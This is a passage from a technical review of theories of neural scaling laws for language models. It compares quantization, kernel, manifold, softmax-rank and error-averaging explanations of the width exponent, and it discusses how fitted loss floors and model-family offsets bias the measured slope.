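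Michaud and colleagues had expected a frequency exponent of 1.08, because the total loss of six Pythia models fell with a parameter exponent of 0.083. That is close to the value Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, which came from a formula with no irreducible loss. If the Chinchilla value of about 0.35 is more accurate, the expected frequency exponent is 1.35, and the measured 1.24 is slightly closer to that than to 1.08. This is weak support at best, because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows values from 1.04 to 1.44, which correspond to width slopes from about 0.1 to 1.3. Their method also gave an exponent of about 1.1 on the artificial task, where the true value was 1.4.

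The predicted slope also depends on the assumption that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. Michaud and colleagues consider a network that, lacking the quantum for some token, falls back on the token's overall frequency p and has a loss of −ln p. Missing a rare quantum then raises the loss on its token more than missing a common one does, which multiplies the power law by a slowly growing logarithm. If α = 2 and width limits the network to one quantum per dimension, their formula gives a slope of 0.88 instead of 1 between widths of 1,000 and 2,000. The width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open models is compatible with this. The agreement shows that a slope slightly below 1 is not a sign of interference, but it is not evidence for the quantization model, because α = 2 is assumed here and not derived from text.

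"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that everything a network learns comes in discrete units, called quanta, and acknowledges that this is its boldest assumption. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than in a single drop. This could mean that most predictions use many quanta, or that no quanta exist.

### Kernels and random features

A more mathematical version of the argument replaces skills with directions of variation in the data. A random-feature model computes a fixed set of random functions of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. Wide enough neural networks can behave approximately like such models, with one feature for each parameter, namely the rate at which the output changes as that parameter changes.

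Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, generated data in a space with very many dimensions, where the variance along the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i^s. These variances are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, and together they form its spectrum. A model with N features can account for roughly N directions. Its loss comes from the variance along the others, which is the same kind of sum as before and falls as N^(−(s−1)). With T training examples and suitable regularisation, the loss of the whole system closely followed

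L ∝ (1/N + 1/T)^(s−1)

The power law lasts only while N and T are both much smaller than the number of dimensions from which the data come.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, reach the same exponent for their resolution-limited regime, where either data or parameters are effectively unlimited and the scarcer resource determines how finely the network can resolve the data. In their variance-limited regime, by contrast, random variation between networks gives a slope of 1 in width. They tested the relation between spectrum and loss using random networks on a simplified set of handwritten digits, and found that the exponents of the spectrum and the loss agreed.

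With one feature per parameter and depth proportional to width, a width exponent of 1 requires s = 4/3. Measurements of language data don't establish this value. Maloney and colleagues plotted the spectrum of GPT-2's 768-dimensional token embeddings of Wikipedia text and found an approximate power law from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards. But the theory requires the spectrum of as many features as the model has parameters, and passing data through further layers can change the exponent. In their image experiment, a single layer of random ReLU units lowered it slightly.

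Even a measured s of 4/3 might not count against superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalue exponent equals the frequency exponent of the features without superposition but differs from it when superposition is strong. On this view, the spectrum depends on both the data and how the network represents it. Interference between features could then produce a particular spectrum, and the kernel description and the superposition account could both be correct.

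### The check against data exponents

The quantization model and the kernel models make different predictions about the data exponent, which allows a test that doesn't involve width at all. Suppose that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. A training set of D samples contains about D·p_k examples that use quantum k, so the rarest one it can teach has a rank proportional to D^(1/α). Substituting this rank into the loss gives a data exponent of (α − 1)/α. In terms of the parameter exponent, this is

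α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N)

Here α_D is the data exponent, written β in the Chinchilla formula. The random-feature models of Maloney and colleagues and the linear models of Bahri and colleagues instead predict α_D = α_N. The table compares both predictions with the two Chinchilla fits.

| Fit | Fitted α_N | Fitted α_D | α_D predicted from quanta | α_D predicted from kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
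| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Michaud and colleagues pointed out that the original fit was slightly closer to their prediction than to equal exponents. The later fit by Besiroglu and colleagues differs from the quantization prediction by 0.11 but from equality by only 0.02. Its data exponent is also larger than its parameter exponent, which is impossible under the quantization formula. The later fit deserves more weight because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original optimizer had stopped too early.

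The result fits the quantization model poorly but does not refute it. Even on the artificial task with an exponent of 1.4, where the quanta certainly existed, the exponent for loss against training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because networks learned the rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes. Large language models mostly see each piece of text once, so more data also means more steps, and the same deviation could occur in them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also derives a joint law from quanta, in which parameters and unique data together determine how many skills a network learns. The Chinchilla formula instead adds separate terms for the two, so exponents fitted with it may not be exactly those of the theory. Nearly equal exponents also don't prove that a kernel theory is right, because two unrelated mechanisms could each give a value near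 1/3.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry instead of frequencies. They suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a smooth surface, or manifold, with d dimensions, and uses its parameters to divide the surface into small regions. With N regions, each has a side length s proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network makes a separate linear approximation in each region, the typical error is proportional to s², and the squared error to s⁴. This gives

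L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy gives the same exponent because its excess over the irreducible loss is approximately quadratic in small errors. In this account, the network leaves out fine detail rather than rare features, and the slope depends on the number of dimensions along which that detail varies.

When depth grows with width, a width slope of 1 requires a parameter exponent of 1/3, and therefore d = 12. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between each of a trained network's last internal vectors and its nearest neighbours. These distances are more similar when the surface has more dimensions. The theory worked well for a simple image classifier and for small networks trained to imitate random networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. For the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they estimated that d was at least 90.

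At the time, the parameter exponent of 0.076 implied a dimension of 53, so prediction and measurement differed by a factor of at least 1.7. A better estimate of the exponent, 0.35, implies a dimension of about 11 and increases the difference to a factor of 8, so the simple version of the theory now fits language models much worse.

Sharma and Kaplan strictly predict only that the exponent is at least 4/d, which is 0.044 for d = 90. Both 0.076 and 0.35 satisfy this. Sharma and Kaplan also explain why the exponent might be much larger. If the task splits into independent parts, a network can learn each part separately, and the exponent depends on the dimension of the most complex part instead of the total. They confirmed this by combining tasks with three and six inputs. Language might similarly consist of many parts with at most 12 dimensions each, but a total dimension of 90 can't establish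 that. The estimate of 90 also depends heavily on the sample, since the vectors from a single passage of 1,024 tokens had a dimension of only about 7.

Other manifold theories use a different constant. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives a parameter exponent of 2/d for transformers, which would lower the required dimension from 12 to 6. It estimates the dimension from token embeddings and compares its predictions with the GPT-2 and Pythia families. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also uses 2/d and reports an effective dimension of about 5.7 for language. But it calculates this dimension by dividing 2 by the Chinchilla exponent, so the result is not evidence for the formula. Testing the formula requires an independent measurement of d, because some value of d will fit any positive slope.

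### The rank of the output scores

Width also restricts a language model's predictions directly, because the output layer computes every score from an internal vector of only m numbers. In a table of all the scores, with one row for each context and one column for each token, every row is a weighted sum of the same m patterns, so the table's rank is at most m. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above m + 1, no model of width m can reproduce them all. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

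At width 1, for example, each token's row is a single number. Suppose the numbers for "tea", "water" and "coffee" are −1, 0 and 1. A positive internal vector makes "coffee" the most probable, a negative one makes "tea" the most probable, and none can make "water" the most probable. At width 2, a model can produce every possible distribution over the three tokens, because three probabilities that add up to 1 have only two free values. By the same count, a model would need a width of 49,999 to produce every possible distribution over 50,000 tokens. Real text presumably needs far fewer patterns, but the number has to be measured.

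The slope again comes from a sum over what the model leaves out. The strength of each pattern in the true table is its singular value. The best table of rank m keeps the m strongest patterns, and its squared error is the sum of the squared singular values of the rest. Cross-entropy is also approximately quadratic in small errors, but it gives more weight to probable tokens. Its slope should be similar if this weighting does not change with rank. If the squared singular values fall as 1/i^s, the loss falls as m^(−(s−1)). A width exponent of 1 requires s = 2, so the singular values themselves would have to fall as 1/i. The limit applies to width itself, so no conversion from parameter count is needed.

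This is difficult to test because the true log-probabilities of text are unknown. Scores from a much larger model could be used instead, but that model's own width limits the rank of its table of scores. The rank limit is still a serious alternative explanation, because it applies to the same layer that Liu and colleagues use as evidence for superposition. A layer that represents all 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions must have overlapping rows, so finding overlap cannot show whether the loss comes from the size of the overlaps or from the patterns that the layer has no room for.

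### Exponents derived from language statistics

The theories so far mostly infer a property of the data from the slope. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, 2026) instead predicts the slope from measured properties of text. This is a more demanding test than choosing a frequency exponent or a dimension to match a known slope. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), the predicted data exponents are between 0.14 and 0.19, in agreement with the early training of language models. But these exponents describe how loss falls with the amount of data, not with model width, and they are well below both Chinchilla values. With these exponents, ten times as much data would reduce the data-limited part of the loss by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the original Chinchilla fit and 2.3 for the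 later one.

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) treats width and depth as separate resources in a simplified linear setting, where a model infers a linear relation from examples in its input. Liu and Gore place it among the theories in which the data and the architecture jointly determine the loss exponent. If that carries over to language models, a width slope of 1 would reflect a particular combination of data and architecture, and changing either could alter it. Liu and Gore object that nobody has properly established the connection between such idealised settings and the training of real language models.

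*On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) considers data ranging from random graphs to natural language. Liu and Gore count it among the papers arguing that power-law losses can arise without power laws in the data. That argument weakens the general case for theories based on omitted features, but it doesn't favour superposition, which is only one of the alternatives.

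Liu and Gore think that generic mechanisms determine the exponents, while the data mainly affect the coefficients. To reconcile this with the success of Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, they suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's output probabilities are fairly flat, the softmax function is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become sharply peaked, and the loss falls with training time with an exponent of about 1/3, regardless of the details of the data. When they fitted the exponent for four Pythia models, excluding the earliest checkpoints, they obtained values from 0.31 to 0.37.

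The proposal is plausible, and those values are clearly steeper than 0.14 to 0.19, but Liu and Gore present it only as one possible reconciliation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so their agreement can't show that the exponent is independent of the data. The argument also concerns training time, from which Liu and Gore derive the scaling with data, and doesn't explain why the width exponent should stop depending on the data late in training. Researchers could test whether it does by training models of several widths on texts with different feature frequencies and comparing the width exponents once the output probabilities had become peaked.

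## Slopes from averaging independent errors

If a wider network contains more units that compute the same thing, and each makes its own random error, the errors partly cancel when the outputs are combined, giving a width exponent of 1. Theories based on omitted features give this exponent only if the data have a particular frequency exponent, spectrum or dimension, but averaging needs no such condition. Averaging is therefore a more direct alternative to superposition, which also predicts an exponent of 1 for many kinds of data.

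### The averaging argument

Suppose that k units each compute the right answer plus an error, and that the network outputs the mean of their results. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². When we square the mean error, the products of different errors average to zero and only the k squares remain:

(1/k²) · kσ² = σ²/k

Doubling the number of units, k, halves the squared error, whatever the task. Cross-entropy follows the same rule when errors are small. If k grows in proportion to the width m, the reducible loss falls as 1/m.

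Units that learn from the same data are unlikely to be fully independent. Let A be the mean squared error of one unit and C the mean product of the errors of two different units. The squared error of their average is then

C + (A − C)/k

With A = 1 and C = 0.1, averaging ten units gives a squared error of 0.19, and averaging a hundred gives 0.109. Averaging cannot remove the shared part, C, but the rest falls exactly as 1/k. A fit with a free constant would therefore give an exponent of 1 and count C as part of the irreducible loss, although C does not come from the unpredictability of text. So partly correlated errors are compatible with a slope of 1, as long as A and C stay the same when the network grows.

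### Fixed data and growing width

In the variance-limited regime described by Bahri and colleagues, networks get wider while the training set stays fixed, and the networks' predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network trained on the same data. A finite-width network's predictions differ from this limit by a random amount that depends on its initial weights, and the variance of this difference is proportional to 1/width. If the loss is a smooth function of the predictions, it exceeds the limiting loss by an amount also proportional to 1/width.

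Bahri and colleagues tested this by training networks on about 100 examples, with widths much larger than the number of examples. They used fully connected and convolutional networks, several datasets, and both squared error and cross-entropy losses. After they subtracted the loss of the infinitely wide network, the slope was close to 1 in each case.

Language models are trained under very different conditions. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Also, only the difference from an infinitely wide network falls as 1/width in the experiments, and even that network makes many errors when trained on so few examples. Bahri and colleagues think the resolution-limited regime, where the exponents depend on the data, is closer to how people train networks in practice.

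### Networks that fit a parabola

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found a slope of 1 in a much simpler setting. They trained networks with one input and a single hidden layer of 10 to 50 neurons to compute y = x². At each width they trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points and took the median loss. Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts an exponent of 4/d for ReLU networks, which is 4 for a single input. The slope for the ReLU networks started at 4 but soon dropped to 1. Networks with SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, had a slope of 1 throughout.

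To find the cause, Liu and Tegmark examined networks with only two SiLU neurons. In the best of these, the neurons were mirror images, with equal biases and opposite input weights. The odd powers of x cancel when such a pair is summed. Training can then set the constant and the coefficient of x² correctly, which leaves an error that begins with x⁴. They called these pairs lottery tickets, a term for small subnetworks that can perform a task well on their own. They proposed that the number of tickets in a network is proportional to its width, and that the output layer averages them.

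They supported this with a comparison between networks of full and half width. If two half-width networks have losses L₁ and L₂ and independent errors, the best weighted average of their outputs has a loss of 1/(1/L₁ + 1/L₂). At widths of 20 and 40, this formula matched the losses of single networks. But when L₁ and L₂ are equal, the formula gives half their value. The comparison therefore mostly confirms again that doubling the width halves the loss, and any mechanism with a slope of 1 would produce the same match.

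A more direct check went against the theory. When Liu and Tegmark sorted the neurons of wider networks into mirror-image pairs, the errors of different pairs were highly correlated. A network of width 10 seemed to contain one independent ticket, while networks of width 30 and 50 seemed to contain two and three. Tripling the number of independent tickets would reduce the loss threefold, but a slope of 1 over this range means a fivefold reduction. In a note now at the head of the paper, Liu and Tegmark call the theory questionable but stand by the measurements. The slope also varied with the function being learned. It was about 1 for x³, but for x⁴ and several other functions the loss levelled off, perhaps because all the tickets shared an error.

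Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, treated neurons as a resource that the parts of a task compete for. They gave a network 1,000 hidden neurons and penalised large weights, so that training left many neurons unused. They varied the number of neurons in use by changing the importance of the task relative to the penalty. The loss on y = x² was roughly inversely proportional to that number.

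They then trained a network to square two inputs separately, giving the two subtasks different weights in the loss. Each active neuron served only one subtask, and the ratio between the two groups stayed constant as the total grew. An optimal division would also keep this ratio constant. If the losses are a/n₁ and b/n₂, with n₁ + n₂ = n, the total loss is lowest when n₁ : n₂ = √a : √b. It is then (√a + √b)²/n, which again has a slope of 1. The same reasoning works for any number of subtasks, so the slope does not depend on how importance is distributed among them.

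Both papers extend the result to language models. If the number of copies grows with width, and depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter exponent is 1/3, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Both papers also say the agreement may be a coincidence. Song and colleagues had to assume that extra layers do not help once a network is deep enough, which conflicts with later evidence that loss falls with depth.

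Song and colleagues also tested whether averaging explained their own slope. They paired the neurons as Liu and Tegmark had done and found that the errors of different pairs mostly had correlations of +1 or −1. Errors with a correlation of +1 do not cancel, while those with a correlation of −1 can cancel completely, so neither makes the error fall gradually as σ²/k. They concluded that averaging did not occur in the experiment. The slope of 1 is well established for these small networks, but what causes it remains uncertain.

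### Barron's bound

A much older theorem gives a rate of 1/n for a broad class of functions. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer of n units. ("Superposition" here just means a weighted sum.) The theorem covers functions for which a certain quantity C_f is finite. To calculate C_f, one breaks the function into waves and adds up their amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency. For inputs within a distance r of the origin, some network with n units has a mean squared error of at most

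(2rC_f)²/n

The proof relies on averaging. Any function in the class is, apart from a constant, a weighted average of infinitely many units of limited size. If we pick n of these units at random according to their weights and take their mean, the expected squared error is at most a constant divided by n. This follows from the same calculation that gave σ²/k. At least one choice of n units must have a squared error no larger than the expected value.

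The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, unlike the 4/d of the manifold theory, although C_f can be very large when there are many inputs. But the result is only an upper bound on the error of the best network, so that error may fall faster than 1/n. The theorem does not show that training finds the best network. Nor does it imply that the units of a trained network are noisy copies of one another, since the random choice is used only in the proof.

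### Whether averaging needs spare capacity

Liu and colleagues object that the averaging model applies mainly to overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. They describe the resource model as one in which parameters do the same task independently and with noise. Song and colleagues, however, had rejected that explanation for their own experiment.

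The objection is reasonable, because a network with spare capacity has room for many copies of the same computation, but a language model with more features than dimensions has other uses for extra width. The parabola is an extreme case of spare capacity, since a single SiLU neuron with sufficiently extreme weights could fit it as closely as desired, though training does not find those weights. Song and colleagues suggest that their networks showed no superposition because the networks were large relative to their tasks.

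Theory for linear models partly supports the objection. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), whichever is scarcer, data or parameters, has an exponent that depends on the data, while the other has an exponent of 1. Averaging therefore also occurs in underparameterized models, but it gives a slope of 1 in the amount of data rather than in model size. This rule doesn't carry over neatly to language models. If they were underparameterized in this sense, their data exponent should be 1, but the Chinchilla fits give 0.28 and 0.37. Barron's theorem also shows that a rate of 1/n doesn't require spare capacity, because the theorem concerns how well a limited number of units can approximate a function given unlimited data.

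More direct evidence comes from Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of different widths on images and text, mostly without repeating data, which is how developers usually train language models. They scaled the initial weights and learning rates so that even very wide networks would keep learning new features. On an easy image task, increasing the width beyond 128 made almost no difference to the loss. On a single pass through a Wikipedia dataset, a transformer needed a width of around 4,000 before further increases made almost no difference.

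Vyas and colleagues separated two reasons why narrow networks do worse than wide ones. Networks of the same width make different predictions if they start from different random weights, and the variance of these predictions falls as 1/width. Averaging the outputs of many such networks removes this variance. Groups of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide network, so variance was not the only problem. The error that remained after averaging was much larger than the error that averaging removed. The gap was greater for harder tasks.

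This changes the objection, but its conclusion largely stands. Random variation proportional to 1/width exists in networks that are not overparameterized, so averaging isn't confined to networks with spare capacity. But averaging explains only a small part of the advantage of width. The experiment averages over separately trained networks, so it does not rule out that units within one network, which train together, divide up their errors in some other way.

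### Averaging across layers

Averaging is better supported as an explanation of how loss depends on depth. Liu and Gore attribute the part of the loss proportional to 1/depth to averaging and the part proportional to 1/width to superposition. The exponents alone do not justify this division, because averaging could produce both parts. The evidence for averaging in depth comes from measurements inside language models.

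*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a transformer might use the updates that its layers add to a token's internal vector. Successive layers might build increasingly abstract descriptions of the text. They might instead move the vector in small steps along a smooth path, so that more layers follow the path more accurately. Or many layers might each approximate the same overall transformation, with errors that partly cancel.

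They measured how far each layer turned the vector in Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, as it processed web text. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. The middle layers turned it much less, and by similar amounts. For 99.6% of tokens, the pattern resembled an idealised one in which every middle layer turns the vector by about 26 degrees. For the remaining 0.4%, the vector stopped turning early, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Extra layers therefore seem to divide the same work more finely instead of adding new levels of abstraction.

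Small, even updates are consistent with both the smooth path and averaging. On a smooth path with many steps, neighbouring updates should point in nearly the same direction, but in the models they were only weakly correlated. Weakly correlated updates can still add up to a large change. If 24 updates each have length 1 and the average cosine between them is 0.1, their shared component contributes 57.6 to the squared length of the total, and their differing components contribute 21.6. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models showed broadly similar patterns, though several of OPT's last layers seemed to have a separate role.

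The two mechanisms also predict different slopes in depth ℓ. Under averaging, each layer contributes an error of order 1/ℓ to the final vector. The sum of ℓ independent errors of this size is of order √ℓ/ℓ = 1/√ℓ, so the squared error falls as 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each layer replaces a short curve with a straight step, which causes an error of order 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their sum is of order √ℓ/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2), so the squared error falls as 1/ℓ³.

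Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested both slopes in small residual networks, which add updates to a vector as transformers do but have no attention. They trained networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the outputs of a fixed 128-layer network of the same width. When the fixed network's layers had independent random weights, there was no smooth path and the slope was close to 1. When all its layers had the same weights, the path was smooth and the slope approached 3 by the end of training.

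A slope of 1 in depth does not prove averaging, because in the smooth case the slope was also near 1 early in training. It stayed that low for much longer when the target probabilities were sharply peaked, because training took far more steps to converge. Next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked too, and language models rarely train until their loss stops falling. The weak correlation between updates is therefore better evidence for averaging than the slope, or than the fitted depth exponent in the Chinchilla data, which is also compatible with 1. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism might produce both the slope and the patterns in the updates. They also think layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. When they traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", one group of layers seemed to retrieve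 information about the Space Needle and a later group to extract "Seattle".

### Why layers might do the same job

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason for the similarity between layers. In attention, a token scores earlier tokens by comparing itself with them, then gathers information from them according to those scores. Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax, which can put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. Linear attention uses the raw scores and can't exclude irrelevant tokens completely.

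Peng and colleagues gave small attention models a list of inputs with numerical labels, followed by a new input. The models had to find the two listed inputs most similar to the new one and output the average of their labels. The loss stopped improving after one or two layers with linear attention, but with softmax attention it kept falling towards a much lower floor. The loss above that floor had a slope close to 1 in depth, and the slope stayed near 1 when the researchers changed how quickly variance fell across the directions of the data.

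In the main model, all layers read the same list, and the output is the average of the layers' separate predictions. The formula C + (A − C)/k is therefore exact, where k is the number of layers. As depth increased, both C and A − C settled to constants, which gives inverse-depth scaling. The shared error C arises because softmax weights are smooth and cannot consistently put exactly half the weight on each of two inputs. The layers make this approximation in slightly different ways, and averaging partly cancels the differences.

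Peng and colleagues point out that the formula alone does not imply a slope of 1, because A and C could change with depth. In their experiment, both become nearly constant under softmax attention. But the main model's design already makes its output an average, so the result explains why layers might do the same job but does not show whether language models average the layers' outputs. Variants in which each layer worked on the previous layer's output showed a similar trend, but no clear theory explains it. Peng and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism is dominant, or even present, in full language models.

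### Telling averaging from interference

Averaging and interference are hard to separate because the 1/m law for overlaps also results from averaging. The dot product of two random directions is a sum of m contributions, one from each coordinate, which partly cancel. In the averaging theories, however, the error comes from each unit's own noise, whereas interference comes from other features present in the input.

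The most obvious test, combining narrow models, might not distinguish averaging from interference. If width helped only by averaging errors, two models of width m would together match one of width 2m, but interference might give the same result. In the cross-entropy expansion for overlapping token directions, the extra loss is proportional to the mean squared cosine between them. If two models arrange their directions independently, averaging their scores halves this quantity, just as doubling the width does. Averaging would not remove most of the loss in the squared-error toy model, because that loss comes from a threshold that distorts active features in the same way in every copy.

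The poor performance of groups of narrow models in Vyas and colleagues' experiments is therefore evidence against both averaging and the simplest version of interference in the output layer. It would not be evidence against that version of interference if separately trained models placed the same tokens close together, because their overlaps would then be similar and would not cancel. Researchers could check this by comparing the overlaps of the same token pairs across models trained from different starting points.

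Measuring the correlation between the errors of different units has similar limits. Strong correlations are evidence against averaging, as they were for the parabola, but weak ones would not rule out interference, because the contributions of different coordinates to an overlap can also be independent. In language models, the errors are also hard to isolate because nobody knows the correct output of an individual unit. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured correlations between whole updates, which contain useful changes as well as errors.

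Changing the features should separate the two mechanisms more clearly. Interference grows when more features are active at once, while the noise in the averaging formula does not directly depend on that number. The total number of features matters too, but mainly when the width comes close to it. With 1,000 features, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is 0.0030 at width 250 and 0.0010 at width 500, so doubling the width reduces it threefold instead of twofold. At width 1,000 it is zero, because every feature can have its own perpendicular direction. Under averaging, the loss would keep halving with each doubling of width, even beyond 1,000. Liu and colleagues' main toy-model experiments used widths well below the number of features. The number of features in natural text is unknown, so a test with transformers would need artificial text built from a known number of them.

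## Measuring the width exponent across open model families

Superposition, omitted features and averaging could each explain a width exponent near 1, so the quality of the measurement matters. Liu and colleagues measured the exponent as 0.91 ± 0.04 in models that other organisations had trained and released. They therefore could not vary width alone, and had to correct statistically for the other differences between the models.

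### One slope and sixteen offsets

The models come from four families: OPT (from Meta), GPT-2 (OpenAI), Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) and Pythia (EleutherAI). They range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of each model once on each of four text datasets: WikiText (Wikipedia articles), C4 (web pages), BookCorpus (books) and the Pile (a mixture of many sources). They then fitted

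L = C_m/m^α_m + L_∖m

where L_∖m is the part of the loss that does not depend on width m. This offset has a separate value for each combination of family and dataset, which makes sixteen values, but all the models share one slope, α_m, and one coefficient, C_m. Liu and colleagues adjusted the 18 parameters together with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, to minimise the squared error. At the fitted slope, doubling the width divides the width-dependent loss by 1.88 instead of 2.

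The offsets account for differences in loss that are the same at every width. Books may be harder to predict than encyclopaedia articles, and a family trained on better text may have a lower loss at all sizes. Without the offsets, these differences would distort the slope, because the families cover different ranges of width. The largest width is 1,600 in GPT-2 and 9,216 in OPT.

Differences between tokenizers are harder to remove. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, three times as many as the other families. A larger vocabulary tends to divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the tokens are 10% longer, a model that predicts the text equally well has a 10% higher loss per token, which raises both the floor and the width-dependent part. The offset can account for the higher floor, but the coefficient of the width-dependent part is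 shared across families, so it cannot adjust for just one.

Suppose the slope is exactly 1 in both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, but C_m is 10% larger in Qwen2.5. If we fit the formula with a shared coefficient to only the narrowest and widest models of each family (widths of 768 and 1,600 for GPT-2, and 896 and 8,192 for Qwen2.5), it matches all four losses perfectly, but with a slope of 0.84. The intermediate sizes and the other families would reduce this error in the real fit, though they might not remove it. Giving each family its own coefficient would be a simple check and add only three parameters.

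An offset also cannot correct for anything that changes with model size within a family. The most important example is depth, which mostly rises with width, so the fitted slope may partly reflect the extra layers. The output layer, where Liu and colleagues look for superposition, can also change. The smaller Qwen2.5 models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, while the larger ones use two separate matrices.

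Models of different sizes may also differ in how close they come to their best achievable loss. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on 300 billion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model but only 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. In the Chinchilla formula, this would not affect the width slope, because the loss due to limited data depends only on the number of tokens and the offset would absorb it. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that the Chinchilla data fit better when each model size has its own data exponent, with most exponents between 0.3 and 0.6. If that is right, the loss due to limited data changes with model size, and the width slope can include part of that change.

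Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is also one of the four test datasets. If the test passages overlap with the training text and larger models memorize more of it, their loss on the Pile falls with width for a reason unrelated to interference.

### How the floor changes the slope

Because the offset includes the irreducible loss, any error in it changes the slope. Suppose the true loss is exactly 2.0 + 1000/m. The table shows what remains after subtracting the correct offset, 2.0, or either of two slightly wrong ones.

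| Width m | Loss | Minus 1.90 | Minus 2.00 | Minus 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.000 | 1.100 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2,000 | 2.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 4,000 | 2.250 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 8,000 | 2.125 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Slope from narrowest to widest | | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

A floor that is 5% too low reduces the exponent to 0.76, and one that is 2.5% too high increases it to 1.22. A floor only 0.03 too low would turn a true exponent of 1 into 0.91. The widest models are the most sensitive, because at width 8,000 an error of 0.05 in the floor is 40% of the reducible loss.

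In principle, a wrong floor is detectable because it bends the points away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. The local slope falls from 0.87 over the first doubling to 0.64 over the last with the floor at 1.90, and rises from 1.08 to 1.42 with the floor at 2.05. But with the lower floor, a power law drawn through the first and last points misses the two middle losses by only about 0.05 and 0.03. Differences in design or training between models could easily hide errors of that size. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends inspecting the residuals as well as the exponent.

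Liu and colleagues fitted the offsets together with the slope instead of assuming a floor. This avoids the errors in the table but makes the slope much less certain. If each of the four losses had an independent error of 0.01, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.02 with a known floor and 0.06 with a fitted one. The range of widths matters even more. For a family with the same underlying loss but only GPT-2's four widths, from 768 to 1,600, the standard error would be about 0.19. GPT-2 alone therefore provides little information about the slope, and the shared estimate must depend mainly on the families that cover a wider range.

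Fitting the floor can also reverse the direction of an error. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that with a known floor, the problem is essentially a linear regression on logarithmic axes, so we can calculate how much influence each measurement has. Suppose the widest model in the table had a loss 0.0125 too high because its developers stopped training early. With the floor fixed at 2.0, that model's reducible loss is 10% too high and the regression gives a slope of 0.96. If we fit the floor as well, the fitted floor rises because the curve seems to level off sooner, and the slope becomes about 1.04. Undertraining the largest models therefore doesn't necessarily make the measured exponent too small, and we cannot assume that correcting for it would move 0.91 closer to 1.

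Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a constant term for the loss floor. Omitting this term changed the parameter exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They warn that fitting a line to the reducible loss requires an extremely accurate estimate of the floor, especially where the curve flattens, and that researchers often cannot get one without fitting the whole curve first.

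Comparisons between exponents can be more reliable than the exponents themselves. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) measured how loss falls with computation in models trained on text and images, with and without a separate image-processing component. Moving the assumed loss floor up or down by as much as 10% left the gap between the two multimodal exponents at 0.077 to 0.078. Lowering the floor reduced every exponent, but one multimodal exponent was still twice the text exponent when the floor was almost zero. The superposition argument lacks this stability because it compares a single exponent with the theoretical value of 1, so an error in the floor affects only one side of the comparison.

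### The choice of fit and range

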